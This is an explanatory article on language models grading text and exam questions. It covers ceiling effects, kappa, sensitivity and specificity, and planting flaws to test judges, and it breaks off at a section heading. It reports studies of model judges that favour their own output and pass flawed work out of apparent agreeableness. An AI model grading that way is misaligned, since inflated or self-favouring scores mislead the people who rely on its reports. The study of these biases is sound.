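# Language models as raters of their own output: ceiling effects and the judgement of question quality

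## How a language model is asked to rate text

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can grade text as well as write it. Someone gives the model an essay, a summary, a chatbot's reply or an exam question, describes what counts as good, and asks for a score. Researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge". They use it to compare AI systems, filter training data, and check text that a model has just produced. The *judge* is the model that rates the text, and the *generator* is the model that wrote it. In *self-evaluation*, one model does both.

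Suppose a teacher has a model write 100 exam questions, then asks the same model to rate each one from 1 to 5, and every question gets a 5. If the prompt listed faults to look for, the scores are weak evidence that the questions have no gross ones, such as garbled sentences. But the teacher can't use the scores to pick the best 20 questions, because they are all the same. The model might also have given a 5 to questions with wrong answer keys, which the teacher could test by slipping some in. And because no student has tried the questions yet, the teacher doesn't know how well they work in an exam.

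Yuan An (2026), in *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research*, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write about 1,065 multiple-choice maths questions in the style of the SAT, the American college entrance test, and then rate each one from 1 to 5 on 24 criteria. The average was 4.89, and 93.4% of the scores were 5s. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, gave the same questions an average of 4.68, with 76% of scores at 5. Both models rated real SAT questions slightly lower, at 4.80 for Gemini and 4.64 for GPT-5-nano, though part of Gemini's gap probably came from real questions that had lost their graphs when converted from PDF. No panel of human experts rated the questions, so the study cannot show which model's ratings were more accurate.

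The choice of judge can move the average much further. For *SPM-Bench* (2026), an automatically written set of questions that tests AI systems on scanning probe microscopy, four models rated the same 200 questions. Their averages ranged from 3.86 out of 5 (GPT-5.5) to 4.74 (Qwen 3.6 Max). *SPM-Bench* treats the overall average of 4.08 as strong evidence of near-expert quality, which is hard to accept when the average varies by almost a full point depending on which model does the rating.

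### From word counts to model judges

Before 2023, automatic grading of generated text mostly relied on metrics such as BLEU, developed for machine translation, and ROUGE, developed for summarization, which measure how many words and short phrases a text shares with a reference text. This works badly for exam questions. A good question scores much lower if it is completely reworded, but hardly lower if one number is changed so that the answer key is wrong. *From Answers to Questions* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that word overlap also doesn't separate questions that need only a remembered fact from those that need several steps of reasoning. Even on news summaries, where reference texts are easy to find, *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) reports that one version of ROUGE had an average correlation of only 0.165 with human ratings, compared with 0.514 for the paper's own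 method, which used GPT-4 as the judge.

In early 2023, researchers began asking chatbots to grade text. *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (2023) asked ChatGPT for one to five stars or a score from 0 to 100. That June, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues tested the approach systematically in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), the field's usual starting point. They collected answers from six chatbots to 80 two-part questions and had 58 people, mostly graduate students, pick the better of two answers. GPT-4 did the same task. Excluding ties, it agreed with a human 85% of the time on the first part of the questions, while two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time.

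That result is narrower than its later reputation suggests, because it concerns choices between two chatbot answers. The choices were often easy, with agreement at about 70% when the two chatbots were close in quality and nearly 100% when they were far apart. Zheng and colleagues did not study exam questions or test whether a 9 out of 10 from GPT-4 was equivalent to a 9 out of 10 from a person.

Researchers have quickly adopted language models as judges of generated text. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,334 conference papers on text generation. Model judges appeared in under 1% of the papers before 2023 and in 46% of those from 2025, compared with 43% for human evaluation. Only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly checked the judge against people. Use has also grown in medicine, where *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) counts 7 studies from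 2024, 81 from 2025, and 46 from the first two months of 2026.

### The parts of a question, and what "good" can mean

Multiple-choice questions are a useful place to examine model judges, because one can compare the judge's opinion with that of experts and also with how people actually answer. Test makers call each question an *item*, meaning the question together with its answer options and its answer key. Here is one:

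> A shop cuts the price of a coat by 20%. A week later it raises the new price by 20%. How does the final price compare with the original?
>
> A. 4% lower
> B. The same
> C. 4% higher
> D. 20% lower

The text above the options is the *stem*. The *key* is A, since 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96. The other options are *distractors*, meant to attract people who do not know the material. A student who thinks the two changes cancel out will choose B, and one who forgets the second change will choose D. NBME, the American body that writes medical licensing exams, notes in its item-writing guide (2021) that a distractor need not be entirely false. If the question is which diagnosis is most likely, the distractors can be possible but less likely diagnoses.

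"Quality" can mean at least six different things for such an item:

- *Clarity.* NBME has a handy check: cover the options and see whether a well-prepared person could still answer. The coat item passes. "Which of the following is true about pseudogout?" does not, because nobody can tell what it is about until they read the options.
- *A correct key.* The marked answer must be right, and no other option may be equally defensible.
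- *Plausible distractors.* If options B to D were "free", "ten times higher" and "a negative price", students could find the key without doing any arithmetic.
- *Fit to a learning goal.* The coat item suits a lesson on successive percentage changes. In a lesson on the area of a circle it would be useless, however well written.
- *Difficulty*, which test makers usually measure as the share of test takers who get the item right.
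- *Discrimination*, or how well success on the item separates stronger from weaker test takers. *Trusting Your Test Results*, a guide to revising exams, gives the example of an item that 68% of high performers and 30% of low performers answered correctly.

A careful reader can tell from the text of a question whether it is clear, whether its answer key is correct and whether it fits the lesson. Difficulty and discrimination describe how a group of test takers performs on the question, so a judge that has only the text can at best predict them. Distractors can be judged only partly from the text, because a teacher may find an option tempting that no student ever picks.

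Model-written items fail on several of these counts. *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (2025) reports that instructors typically had to generate at least 15 items to get five good ones for their data science courses. The faults in the rejected items included invented concepts, duplicated options, stems that gave away the answer, and a focus on trivia. A different model with a better prompt might do better. A top mark for "quality" is still of little use without knowing which of these faults could have lowered it.

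Averaging scores across criteria can hide a low score on one of them. In Yuan An's study, GPT-5-nano gave Gemini's questions 4.99 for not inventing missing context and 3.37 for how deeply they tested the intended skill. The overall score of 4.68 averages these two criteria with 22 others, many of which concern grammar, formatting and other things that current models rarely get wrong.

### From prompt to score

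A language model rates text in response to a prompt, and much of what the score means depends on the prompt's wording. For example, Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt for EQGBench, their Chinese-language benchmark of models that write school questions. It first gives the judge model the role of an exam designer with 20 years of experience. It then describes a single dimension of quality, such as whether the question covers the topic the user requested, and a scale (0 for the wrong topic, 1 for a loose connection, 2 for coverage). After that, it gives two worked examples, one that deserves a 0 and one that deserves a 2. The rest of the prompt contains the user's request, the question to be rated, notes on hard cases and a format for the reply.

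Under one of those notes, a question earns the full 2 points if any part of it touches the topic, even a single answer option. But in their general description of the scale, Zhou and colleagues label a 2 "Excellent" and reserve it for questions that cover the topic accurately and fully. Anyone who saw only the label would think a 2 was harder to earn than it was.

The prompt writer must also decide how the judge will use the answer key. A judge that reads a proposed answer before working out its own can be misled by it. In a small test by Zheng and colleagues on ten maths problems, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. The failures fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem first, and to 3 when it solved the problem in a separate session and then received its own solution as a reference. Models have become far better at mathematics since 2023, but the precaution takes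 very little effort.

The reply contains a score and usually some written reasoning. Their order matters because a language model writes one *token* (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. Zhou and colleagues had the judge write its justification first, so the score could draw on it. *Can LLMs Ask Good Questions?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts the rating on the first line and the justification on the second. In that order, the score can't draw on written reasoning unless the model reasons privately before it replies, as many newer models do.

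The score itself is a token too, which allows a refinement. Before writing it, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Instead of taking the digit that the model happens to write, Liu and colleagues average all the permitted scores, weighted by those probabilities:

score = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + … + p(5) × 5

G-Eval scores a text by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If a model puts 80% on a 5, 15% on a 4 and 5% on a 3, its most likely reply is "5" but its weighted score is 4.75. GPT-4 did not reveal its probabilities at the time, so G-Eval estimated them from 20 sampled replies per text. The weighting was meant to reduce ties, which were common because one digit often dominated the ratings and the models tended to give whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals.

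Zhou and colleagues ran each rating three times and kept the most common score, or the mean if all three differed. Researchers then average the scores across criteria and items to get one figure for the whole set, or they discard every item that scores below a cutoff. A cutoff of 4, for example, would remove none of the teacher's 100 questions.

### Three ways to put the question

*Direct scoring* means rating one text alone on a numeric scale. For example, the judge might give the coat item a 4 on a scale such as An's, where 5 means no issues, 3 means noticeable problems that could affect learning, and 1 means a fundamentally broken item. One hundred items need only one hundred ratings, so direct scoring is the natural choice for large sets. Zheng and colleagues warned that it can miss small differences between two texts, and that absolute scores are likely to shift when the judge changes.

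In *pairwise comparison* the judge gets two texts and names the better one, or declares a tie. If the coat item is paired with a version that has the absurd distractors ("free", "a negative price"), the judge should prefer the original. This brings out a difference that two separate ratings of 5 would hide. It doesn't show how good either text is, since one of two bad items can still win. It also requires many comparisons, since 100 items make 4,950 possible pairs. The order of the texts can also change the result. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers and then swapped them, it gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. Their remedy was to run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the two runs agreed.

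In the same study, GPT-4's direct scores, once converted into comparisons, matched human choices 85% of the time, as did its pairwise verdicts. That figure excludes ties, and a judge that gave every answer the same mark, such as the top one, would produce only ties. With ties included, direct scoring matched the humans in 60% of cases and pairwise comparison in 66%.

*Rubric scoring* replaces the scale with a list of yes-or-no criteria. For the coat item, the list might be: exactly one option is correct; a student could answer with the options covered; every distractor reflects a common mistake; no option stands out by its length. A strict judge might say no to the third, because no obvious mistake leads to "4% higher", and the item would score three out of four. The judge's answers also show why the item lost a point. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*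 (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) describes this format as increasingly popular, partly because it needs neither a numeric scale nor a second text.

The rating then depends on which criteria are on the list. Boston University's *Best Practice MCQ* (2025), a checklist for people who write medical exam questions, could serve as a rubric, with criteria such as a single correct answer and options of similar length. But it also requires five options and a relevant clinical vignette. The coat item fails both requirements, though neither matters in a maths class. Conversely, a fault missing from the list doesn't lower an item's score.

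### Whose text is it?

A model acting as judge may have written the text itself, belong to the same family as the model that wrote it, or be unrelated to that model. The larger and smaller versions of Google's Gemma 3, for example, belong to one family. Pombal and colleagues separate the three cases because a judge's tendency to favour its own text, known as self-preference, can extend to text from other models in its family. They add that "unrelated" is a loose term, since many models have learned from similar data or from each other's output.

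In self-evaluation, a model rates its own output, meaning text that the same model produced. It does not need any memory of writing that text. In Yuan An's study, the judges received no information about where a question came from.

All three relations occur in EQGBench. Zhou and colleagues used the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to judge questions from 46 models, including DeepSeek-R1 itself, its relative DeepSeek-V3, and dozens from other companies. On four of the five dimensions, it gave its own questions between 1.91 and 1.99 out of 2 in every subject. It gave nearly the same marks to an unrelated model, ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro, so the high marks could reflect good questions or a generous judge just as well as favouritism. The fifth dimension was whether the question used a realistic setting that mattered for solving it, with 2 points for yes and 0 for no. DeepSeek-R1 gave its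 own maths questions an average of 0.17 on this dimension.

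## What a ceiling of top scores does to a measurement

A *ceiling effect* occurs when so many items get the top score that the scores no longer separate them, as with the teacher's 100 questions that all got a 5. High scores amount to a ceiling effect only if they hide differences between good and bad items.

Suppose experts check 100 exam questions and find that 80 are sound and 20 are flawed, with either a wrong answer key or a second defensible answer. On a scale of 1 to 5, they give each sound question a 4 and each flawed question a 2. A model then rates the same questions and gives higher scores.

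### Shifted, compressed and saturated scores

If the judge scores everything one point too high, the ranking stays the same. Sound items get 5 and flawed ones get 3, so anyone who wants the best 80 can still pick them. The average is too high (4.6, against the experts' 3.6) and a cutoff of 3 no longer removes the flawed items, but subtracting one point from every score fixes both problems.

The two judges in An's study look like an example of this in their overall averages, but the offset between them varied widely across single criteria. Gemini's overall averages were 0.16 to 0.21 higher than GPT-5-nano's on all three sets of questions (real SAT questions, Gemini's own and GPT-5-nano's), and both judges put the three sets in the same order. For the real SAT questions, though, GPT-5-nano's average was 1.09 points below Gemini's for cognitive engagement and 0.82 points above it for not inventing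 context. Subtracting 0.2 from every Gemini score would slightly narrow the first gap and widen the second.

Compressing the scores into a narrow band does more harm, because noise can then hide the difference between sound and flawed items. Suppose the judge's scores average 4.8 for sound items and 4.6 for flawed ones, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each group. A randomly chosen sound item then outscores a randomly chosen flawed one only about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With the experts' two-point gap and the same noise, the sound item would score higher practically every time. Multiplying the scores to widen the gap doesn't help, because it increases the noise in proportion. If errors are independent across ratings, averaging nine ratings per item cuts the standard deviation to 0.1 and raises the 68% to 92%. Averaging doesn't correct an error the judge repeats every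 time, such as overlooking a wrong answer key.

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found that scores were severely compressed when two freely downloadable models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed 165 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Human reviewers' scores averaged 3.4 for clear rejections, 5.4 for borderline papers and 6.8 for clear acceptances. When the models saw only the text, their averages for every group lay between 7.0 and 7.2. Their scores were close to the human scores for clear acceptances but at least 3.6 points too high for clear rejections, so subtracting the same amount from every score would not correct them.

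Rounding can saturate scores that are already close together near the top. A judge that must reply with a whole number turns both 4.8 and 4.6 into 5, and if this happens to all 100 items, the scores are saturated. Rescaling can't undo this, because any formula changes every 5 in the same way, whether the item is sound or flawed. Someone has to rate the items again in a different way. A plain shift can also saturate the scores, because the scale stops at 5. If a judge is one point too generous, items worth 4 and 5 both get a 5.

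Saturation is usually partial. In An's study, 5.2% of Gemini's scores for its own questions were 3s or 4s, and 1.4% were 1s or 2s. Those low scores may still point to real faults, so they are worth checking first.

Scores can also cluster below the top of the scale. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini rated its own answers to 2,284 tasks. On a scale of 0 to 5, it gave a 5 in 78.9% of cases. On a deliberately odd scale of 6.2 to 7.2, its most common score was 7.0, in 58.5% of cases. Converted to a scale of 0 to 100, a 7.0 becomes an 80. A preference for round numbers is a more likely explanation for this lower score than reservations about the answers.

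### Two judges compared

Researchers often reduce scores to verdicts, for instance by passing items that score 4 or 5 and flagging the rest. Judge A gives all 100 items a 5, so it passes everything. Judge B flags 15 of the 20 flawed items, but also 10 of the 80 sound ones.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed items flagged | 0 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Sound items passed | 80 of 80 | 70 of 80 |
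| Agreement with experts | 80% | 85% |
| Sensitivity | 0 | 0.75 |
| Specificity | 1 | 0.875 |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.57 |

Agreement is the share of items on which the judge and the experts reach the same verdict. Judge A agrees with the experts on all 80 sound items and none of the flawed ones, so its agreement is 80%. Judge B agrees with them on 70 sound items and 15 flawed ones, so its agreement is 85%. The two figures are only five points apart, even though Judge A identified none of the flawed items. Judge A's agreement depends entirely on the share of sound items in the set, so it would have been 95% if 95 of the 100 items had been sound.

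*Sensitivity* is the share of flawed items that the judge flags, which is 0/20 for Judge A and 15/20 for Judge B. *Specificity* is the share of sound items that the judge passes, which is 80/80 for Judge A and 70/80 for Judge B. If a paper reported only specificity, Judge A would look impressive even though it flagged none of the flawed items.

*Kappa* subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each of them passes an item:

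kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Judge A passes every item and the experts pass 80%. If their verdicts were independent, they would both pass an item 1 × 0.8 = 80% of the time and both flag one 0 × 0.2 = 0% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.80, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.80) / 0.20 = 0. Judge B passes 75% of the items, so its chance agreement is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. Its kappa is (0.85 − 0.65) / 0.35, or about 0.57, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement.

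For the same reason, real tools can look much better than they are. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (Moore and Diana, 2026), a review of software that checks exam questions, re-examines SAQUET, a program that looks for 19 kinds of fault. SAQUET matched human labels on 94.13% of 5,149 decisions. But the humans had found a fault in only 356 of those decisions, so a program that never flagged anything would have matched them 93.09% of the time. SAQUET is very good at spotting some faults, such as "none of the above" options, but the overall percentage doesn't show which faults it catches.

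Moore and Diana also describe a method that flags a question when two models give the same answer and that answer differs from the key. In a test on clinical pharmacology questions, its specificity was 92.9% and its sensitivity 35.3%. Those percentages are consistent with the method flagging 6 of 17 problem questions and 5 of 70 others, which makes the overall agreement 82%, compared with 80% if it had passed every question. The method may still be useful for deciding which questions a human should check first, since more than half of its flags were right.

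### High agreement, zero kappa

Human raters can produce the same odd-looking numbers. In *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions*, Takami, Tateisi and colleagues (2026) used Japan's national school assessment to build a test for AI systems. Two of the researchers marked the models' written answers right or wrong. On GPT-5's ten maths answers, they agreed 70% of the time and their kappa was 0. Together with their average pass rate of 85%, these figures mean that one of them must have accepted all ten answers and the other seven. The first rater is in the same position as Judge A. Chance agreement is 1 × 0.7, the same as the observed agreement, so kappa is 0 however carefully the other rater worked.

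The same two people also agreed on 70% of GPT-4o's answers to those ten questions, this time with a kappa of 0.40. Both had failed about half of the answers, so they were less likely to agree by chance. Takami and colleagues attribute the earlier kappa of 0 to a *prevalence effect*, in which kappa can be low even though raters usually agree, because most cases fall into one category. A kappa of 0 therefore doesn't mean that the raters disagreed about everything, but we still can't tell whether the lenient rater missed three errors or the stricter one was too harsh.

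Kappa can be undefined when raters agree completely. Both raters marked all four of one model's answers in Japanese language as wrong, so observed and chance agreement were both 100%, and the formula divides zero by zero.

Prevalence can also change kappa when the judge stays the same. If Judge B rates a better set, with 96 sound items and 4 flawed ones, at the same sensitivity and specificity, it flags 3 of the flawed items and 12 of the sound ones. Agreement rises from 85% to 87%, but chance agreement rises to 0.822 and kappa drops from 0.57 to 0.27. Sensitivity and specificity are therefore safer for comparing judges across sets of different quality, but they don't show what share of the flags are correct. That share falls from 15 of 25 in the original set to 3 of 15 in the better one.

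Prevalence may not explain every low value, however. In *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal*, Kokkas, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three experts answer questions about each of 24 cancer research papers. At least two of the three gave the same answer to 92% of the multiple-choice questions. Yet Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa that can handle more than two raters, was only 0.34. Kokkas and colleagues decided that alpha didn't reflect the broader pattern and designed their own measures. But "at least two of three" is a generous standard, because three people answering a yes-or-no question always meet it.

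### Filters, correlations and error bars

Used as a filter, Judge A removes nothing, while Judge B leaves 75 items, 5 of them flawed. Judge B cuts the share of flawed items from 20% to about 7%, but it also removes ten good ones.

Correlation, the usual way to compare a judge's scores with expert scores, is undefined for Judge A, because the formula divides by the standard deviation of each rater's scores and Judge A's is zero. Statistical software typically returns an error or a blank. A researcher who averages the correlations over ten criteria can easily skip the blanks, and the average then leaves out every criterion on which the judge gave everything the same score.

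When scores are nearly constant, a rank correlation can still be computed, but it can mislead. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) audited five judges that rated the answers of an AI coach for dental hygiene students. In four of six batches, GPT-6.1 Sol gave every answer the top score for following instructions. On relevance, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each gave the top score more than 90% of the time, and their scores were identical for 92% of the answers. On correctness, where both used more of the scale, only 44% of their scores were identical. Their rank correlations were nearly the same, at 0.56 for relevance and 0.58 for correctness, so the much higher agreement on relevance does not show that they ordered the answers more alike. DeShong and colleagues point out that ties at the top raise exact agreement and lower rank correlation,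 so a low correlation between such scores need not mean poor judgement either.

The error bar may be the most misleading number. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of items, so Judge A's result is 5.00 ± 0.00. The zero means only that another batch of similar items would probably get 5s too, though it looks like extreme precision. In An's study, Gemini gave its own questions an average of 4.89, with a standard deviation of 0.15 over 1,065 items, which makes the 95% margin about 0.01. GPT-5-nano's average for the same questions was 0.21 lower, more than twenty times that margin.

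A ceiling also hides differences between generators. If one model writes 5 flawed questions per hundred and another writes 40, Judge A gives both an average of 5.0. Equal scores near the top may therefore not mean equal quality. An tested whether the three sets of questions were equivalent on each of the 24 criteria, and eight criteria passed with both judges and both methods of analysis. On seven of those eight, both judges gave every set an average above 4.8. The questions may have been equally good in those respects, or they may have had faults that neither judge noticed.

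Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had this problem in *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers*, which compared three ways of having a model design school lessons: a single simple prompt, a chain of specialised agents, and a group of agents that discussed and revised each other's drafts. They tried each method with four versions of Gemini, producing 120 lesson activities across the 12 combinations. A model judge gave all 120 activities 3 out of 3 for both alignment with the learning goals and active learning. Twenty teachers who rated the activities from one Gemini version did see a difference in active learning, and rated the discussion method above the chain.

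The totals, out of 11, were less badly affected. For the activities that the teachers also rated, the judge's averages were 10.6 for discussion, 10.2 for the single prompt and 10.1 for the chain. The teachers' averages were 10.05, 9.55 and 9.05. The order is the same, but the judge's range is half as wide.

The teachers' scores are a weak reference here. They were also close to the top, the differences in their totals were not clearly larger than chance, and the kappa among the teachers was −0.016. In their written comments, which were far more informative, the teachers praised the discussion method for creative ideas and ready-to-use worksheets, and found some of the chain's lessons generic. The rubric had no criterion for creativity or for how much editing a lesson needed, so it caused part of the ceiling effect, and a stricter judge would not have removed that part.

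### Planting flaws to test the judge

A judge that gives only 5s may be right, since the items might all be good. For *ChemExplain* (2026), a set of chemistry questions for testing AI systems, eight chemists rated 600 questions that a model judge had accepted. Their scores averaged 4.53, and every question also met the acceptance threshold of 4.0 under their scores. The chemists also rated 60 rejected questions without knowing the judge's decision, and their average matched the judge's at 3.68.

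A judge can also give mostly top scores and still separate good answers from bad ones. GPT-5-mini, which gave 5s 78.9% of the time, had an AUROC of 0.913 on the science and maths questions where Kim and colleagues could check the answers. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Judge A's AUROC is 0.5, because every comparison is a tie, and Judge B's is 0.81.

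When scores bunch near the top of the scale, having a second model score the same outputs is an easy way to look for the cause. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) reports that Qwen models gave most solutions to a set of maths problems scores near 10 out of 10, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS models used much of the scale for the same solutions. The solutions alone therefore can't explain why Qwen's scores bunched together. But a wide spread doesn't show that a judge is accurate, since random scores would also cover the whole scale.

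A tester can check whether top scores are informative by inserting items with known flaws and seeing whether the scores fall. In the coat question, for example, a shop cuts a price by 20% and later raises it by 20%. Changing the rise to 25% returns the coat to its original price, so option B becomes correct while the key still lists A. The tester could damage 20 questions in this way, mix them with intact ones, and have the judge rate each question in a separate session. If the damaged questions drop to 2 or 3 and the intact ones keep their 5s, a 5 is evidence of a correct key. If the damaged questions also get 5s, the teacher can't learn anything about the keys from the original 5s.

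DeShong and colleagues ran a version of this test by accident. Thirty-five of the coach's answers ran until they hit the length limit, and nearly all of them ended in repeated, unrelated or invented text. Two of the judges, Gemma-4-31B-it and Granite-4.2-30B, gave the top relevance score to 97% and 99% of all answers, so their ceilings looked alike. Gemma's average relevance score was 0.63 out of 1 on the broken answers and 0.998 on the other answers in the same batches. Granite's averages were 0.98 and 0.99.

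The intact questions matter as much as the damaged ones, because a judge that marks everything down would otherwise pass the test. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of judges that check the work of AI agents, one judge flagged 45% of the faults in a hard-to-spot group but also 33% of the runs with no fault, and another flagged every fault-free run. The number of intact items matters too. A third judge raised no false alarms in 100 fault-free runs, which is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. *EngTrace* (2025), a test of engineering reasoning, shows the judge a damaged step and, separately, the same step intact, and gives credit only if the judge flags the damaged version and not the intact one. This strict rule would suit exam questions well.

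The flaws should also vary in how hard they are to find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a first attempt with 100 errors inserted into ten psychology papers. The models found them so easily that their scores hit a ceiling too, and the later version relied partly on deleting important passages. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) varied the difficulty from the start, making one clean copy and three damaged copies of each of 30 papers, with errors at three levels. A subtle numerical error changed the second decimal of a figure, while a blatant one made percentages add up to more than 100. With the same one-sentence prompt on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%.

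Alharbi also planted 145 errors in 55 of the conference papers. The two models whose scores had bunched around 7 caught 12.1% of them, or 22.2% when prompted to check claims against the results. Those models are much weaker than GPT-5.5, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. Still, the judges that gave high scores to everything also missed most of the errors. Both studies counted whether a written review mentioned the error. Testing a rating requires checking the score itself, because a judge can describe a fault and still give a 5.

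Success at detecting one kind of flaw doesn't carry over to others. Moore and Diana cite a study of dental exam questions in which GPT-4 found all 7 duplicate questions but only 1 of 23 that were off topic and 1 of 6 with a wrong or missing answer. It would have had a perfect score on a test containing only duplicates. A judge that reacts correctly to every planted change may also still apply the wrong standard of quality. *MAWILE* (2026), a tool for testing judges with altered inputs, acknowledges that this limit applies to its own results. Such a judge could mark down every wrong key in the maths set and still give a 5 to a question on the area of a circle in a lesson about percentages.

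## Why scores bunch at the top, and what spreads them out

A set of questions can get all 5s because the questions are good, because the scale has too few steps, or because the judge is lenient. Researchers have suggested several reasons for the leniency but tested only some of them. Their experiments mostly use chatbot answers rather than exam questions.

### How often judges tie

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve freely downloadable models as judges, three of which had extra training for that role. The models rated answers to 5,000 prompts from a public training set, which has two answers per prompt, one that GPT-4 preferred and one that it rejected. Each model rated every answer separately, ten times from 1 to 5 and then ten times from 1 to 10. The models' output included some randomness, so the repeated ratings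 showed how stable the scores were.

The judges' scores were not very stable across runs. The most consistent judges gave their most common score in 70–80% of runs, and the least consistent in only 40–50%. Preferred answers often scored above 8 out of 10, but rejected answers also scored high, averaging between 7 and 8 with Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1.

On a scale of 1 to 5, Llama 70B gave the preferred answer a higher score in 50.1% of pairs and a higher or equal score in 92.6%. It therefore tied 42.5% of pairs and put only 7.4% in the wrong order. For InternLM2.5 20B, the first two figures were 16.9% and 85.9%, so it tied 69% of pairs.

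A rejected answer may still be decent, since it only lost to another answer. The rubric for the ten-point scale describes a 7 as "strong" and a 5 as moderately helpful, so six of the ten levels are for answers that are at least passable. This makes an average above 7 for rejected answers weaker evidence of leniency than it first appears. The printed prompt for that scale also asks for a whole number from 1 to 5, but the high averages suggest that the judges followed the rubric instead. The ties are harder to justify, because GPT-4 had found a difference within each pair.

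Newer models also often give tied scores. In *Agents-as-Peers* (January 2026), Margalit, Avram and colleagues had 12 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, answer 420 questions and rate one another's answers from 1 to 10. When a model rated two answers to the same question, it gave them the same score 35% of the time.

### Text that looks good on its own

Girrbach and colleagues think judges are generous because most answers seem strong when there is no reference answer to compare them with. This is plausible for exam questions too. The coat question with "free" and "ten times higher" as options is grammatical and has the right key, and a judge might find nothing wrong with it until it was shown the version with realistic distractors.

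This account is still a conjecture. One could test it by having the same judge rate the same answers with and without a good reference answer, and checking whether the weaker answers score lower when the reference is shown. Girrbach and colleagues say that showing both answers together can help, but they don't measure by how much.

Rating items in isolation seems to explain only part of the bunching. Human reviewers of conference papers also rate one paper at a time, yet in Alharbi's study they scored clear rejections far below clear acceptances, while the two models gave both groups nearly the same scores. The judges in *Agents-as-Peers* saw all the answers to a question together and still tied a third of the pairs.

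Some high scores are deserved. *Agents-as-Peers* reports that one author rated 588 of the models' answers by hand and gave 90.3% of them at least 7 out of 10. A judge that gave most of those answers a 7 or more would be roughly right, although it could still be wrong about which ones deserved less.

### Too agreeable, or unable to find the fault?

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) called leniency "agreeableness bias" and measured it on a task where experts could judge what was right. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Experts spent about 200 hours checking feedback from additional models, which brought the number of models with human labels to six of the fourteen.

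Most judges passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but flagged less than 25% of the invalid feedback. In the terms used here, their specificity was above 0.96 and their sensitivity below 0.25. (Jain and colleagues call these the true positive rate and the true negative rate, because they count valid feedback as the positive case.)

Overall agreement can hide a judge's failure to catch invalid feedback, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. Out of 1,000 pieces, a judge with a specificity of 0.96 and a sensitivity of 0.25 would pass 888 of the 925 valid ones and flag 19 of the 75 invalid ones. It would agree with the experts 91% of the time, slightly less often than a judge that passed everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest sensitivity, at 0.535, and the lowest specificity, at 0.838. On the same 1,000 pieces, it would catch about twice as many invalid ones but agree with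 the experts only about 82% of the time.

The word "agreeableness" suggests that the judges' leniency comes from training. Developers train chatbots on human preferences, people may prefer agreeable replies, and a model might carry the habit over into grading. Jain and colleagues do not test this, and their figures would look the same if the judges passed bad feedback because they failed to find the mistakes. Checking feedback on code is hard, because the judge has to work out what the student's program does, what it should do, and whether the suggested fix would work. Comparing one model's scores before and after preference training would test the first explanation, and telling the judge where the mistake is would test the second.

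Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, came close to doing the latter. For each of 302 chatbot answers about Egyptian or Iraqi Arabic, a native speaker listed the errors, with a penalty for each, and the points to award for what a good answer should contain. Five models then applied the list without seeing the native speaker's verdicts, so they only had to confirm the errors rather than find them. Four of the five still scored the answers too high on average: Grok 4.3 by 2.0 percentage points, Gemini 3.1 Pro by 3.3, Claude Opus 4.7 by 6.1 and Qwen 3.7 Plus by 6.6. GPT-5.4 scored them 1.1 points too low.

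This suggests that failing to find errors is not the only source of leniency, but the study's design made that result more likely. The list contained only errors that the expert had already found, so a judge that got one wrong could only raise the score. Only one expert graded each answer, so some of the differences may be due to the expert's mistakes.

### Digits and languages

Two other influences on scores have better experimental support, because researchers changed one thing and kept the text the same.

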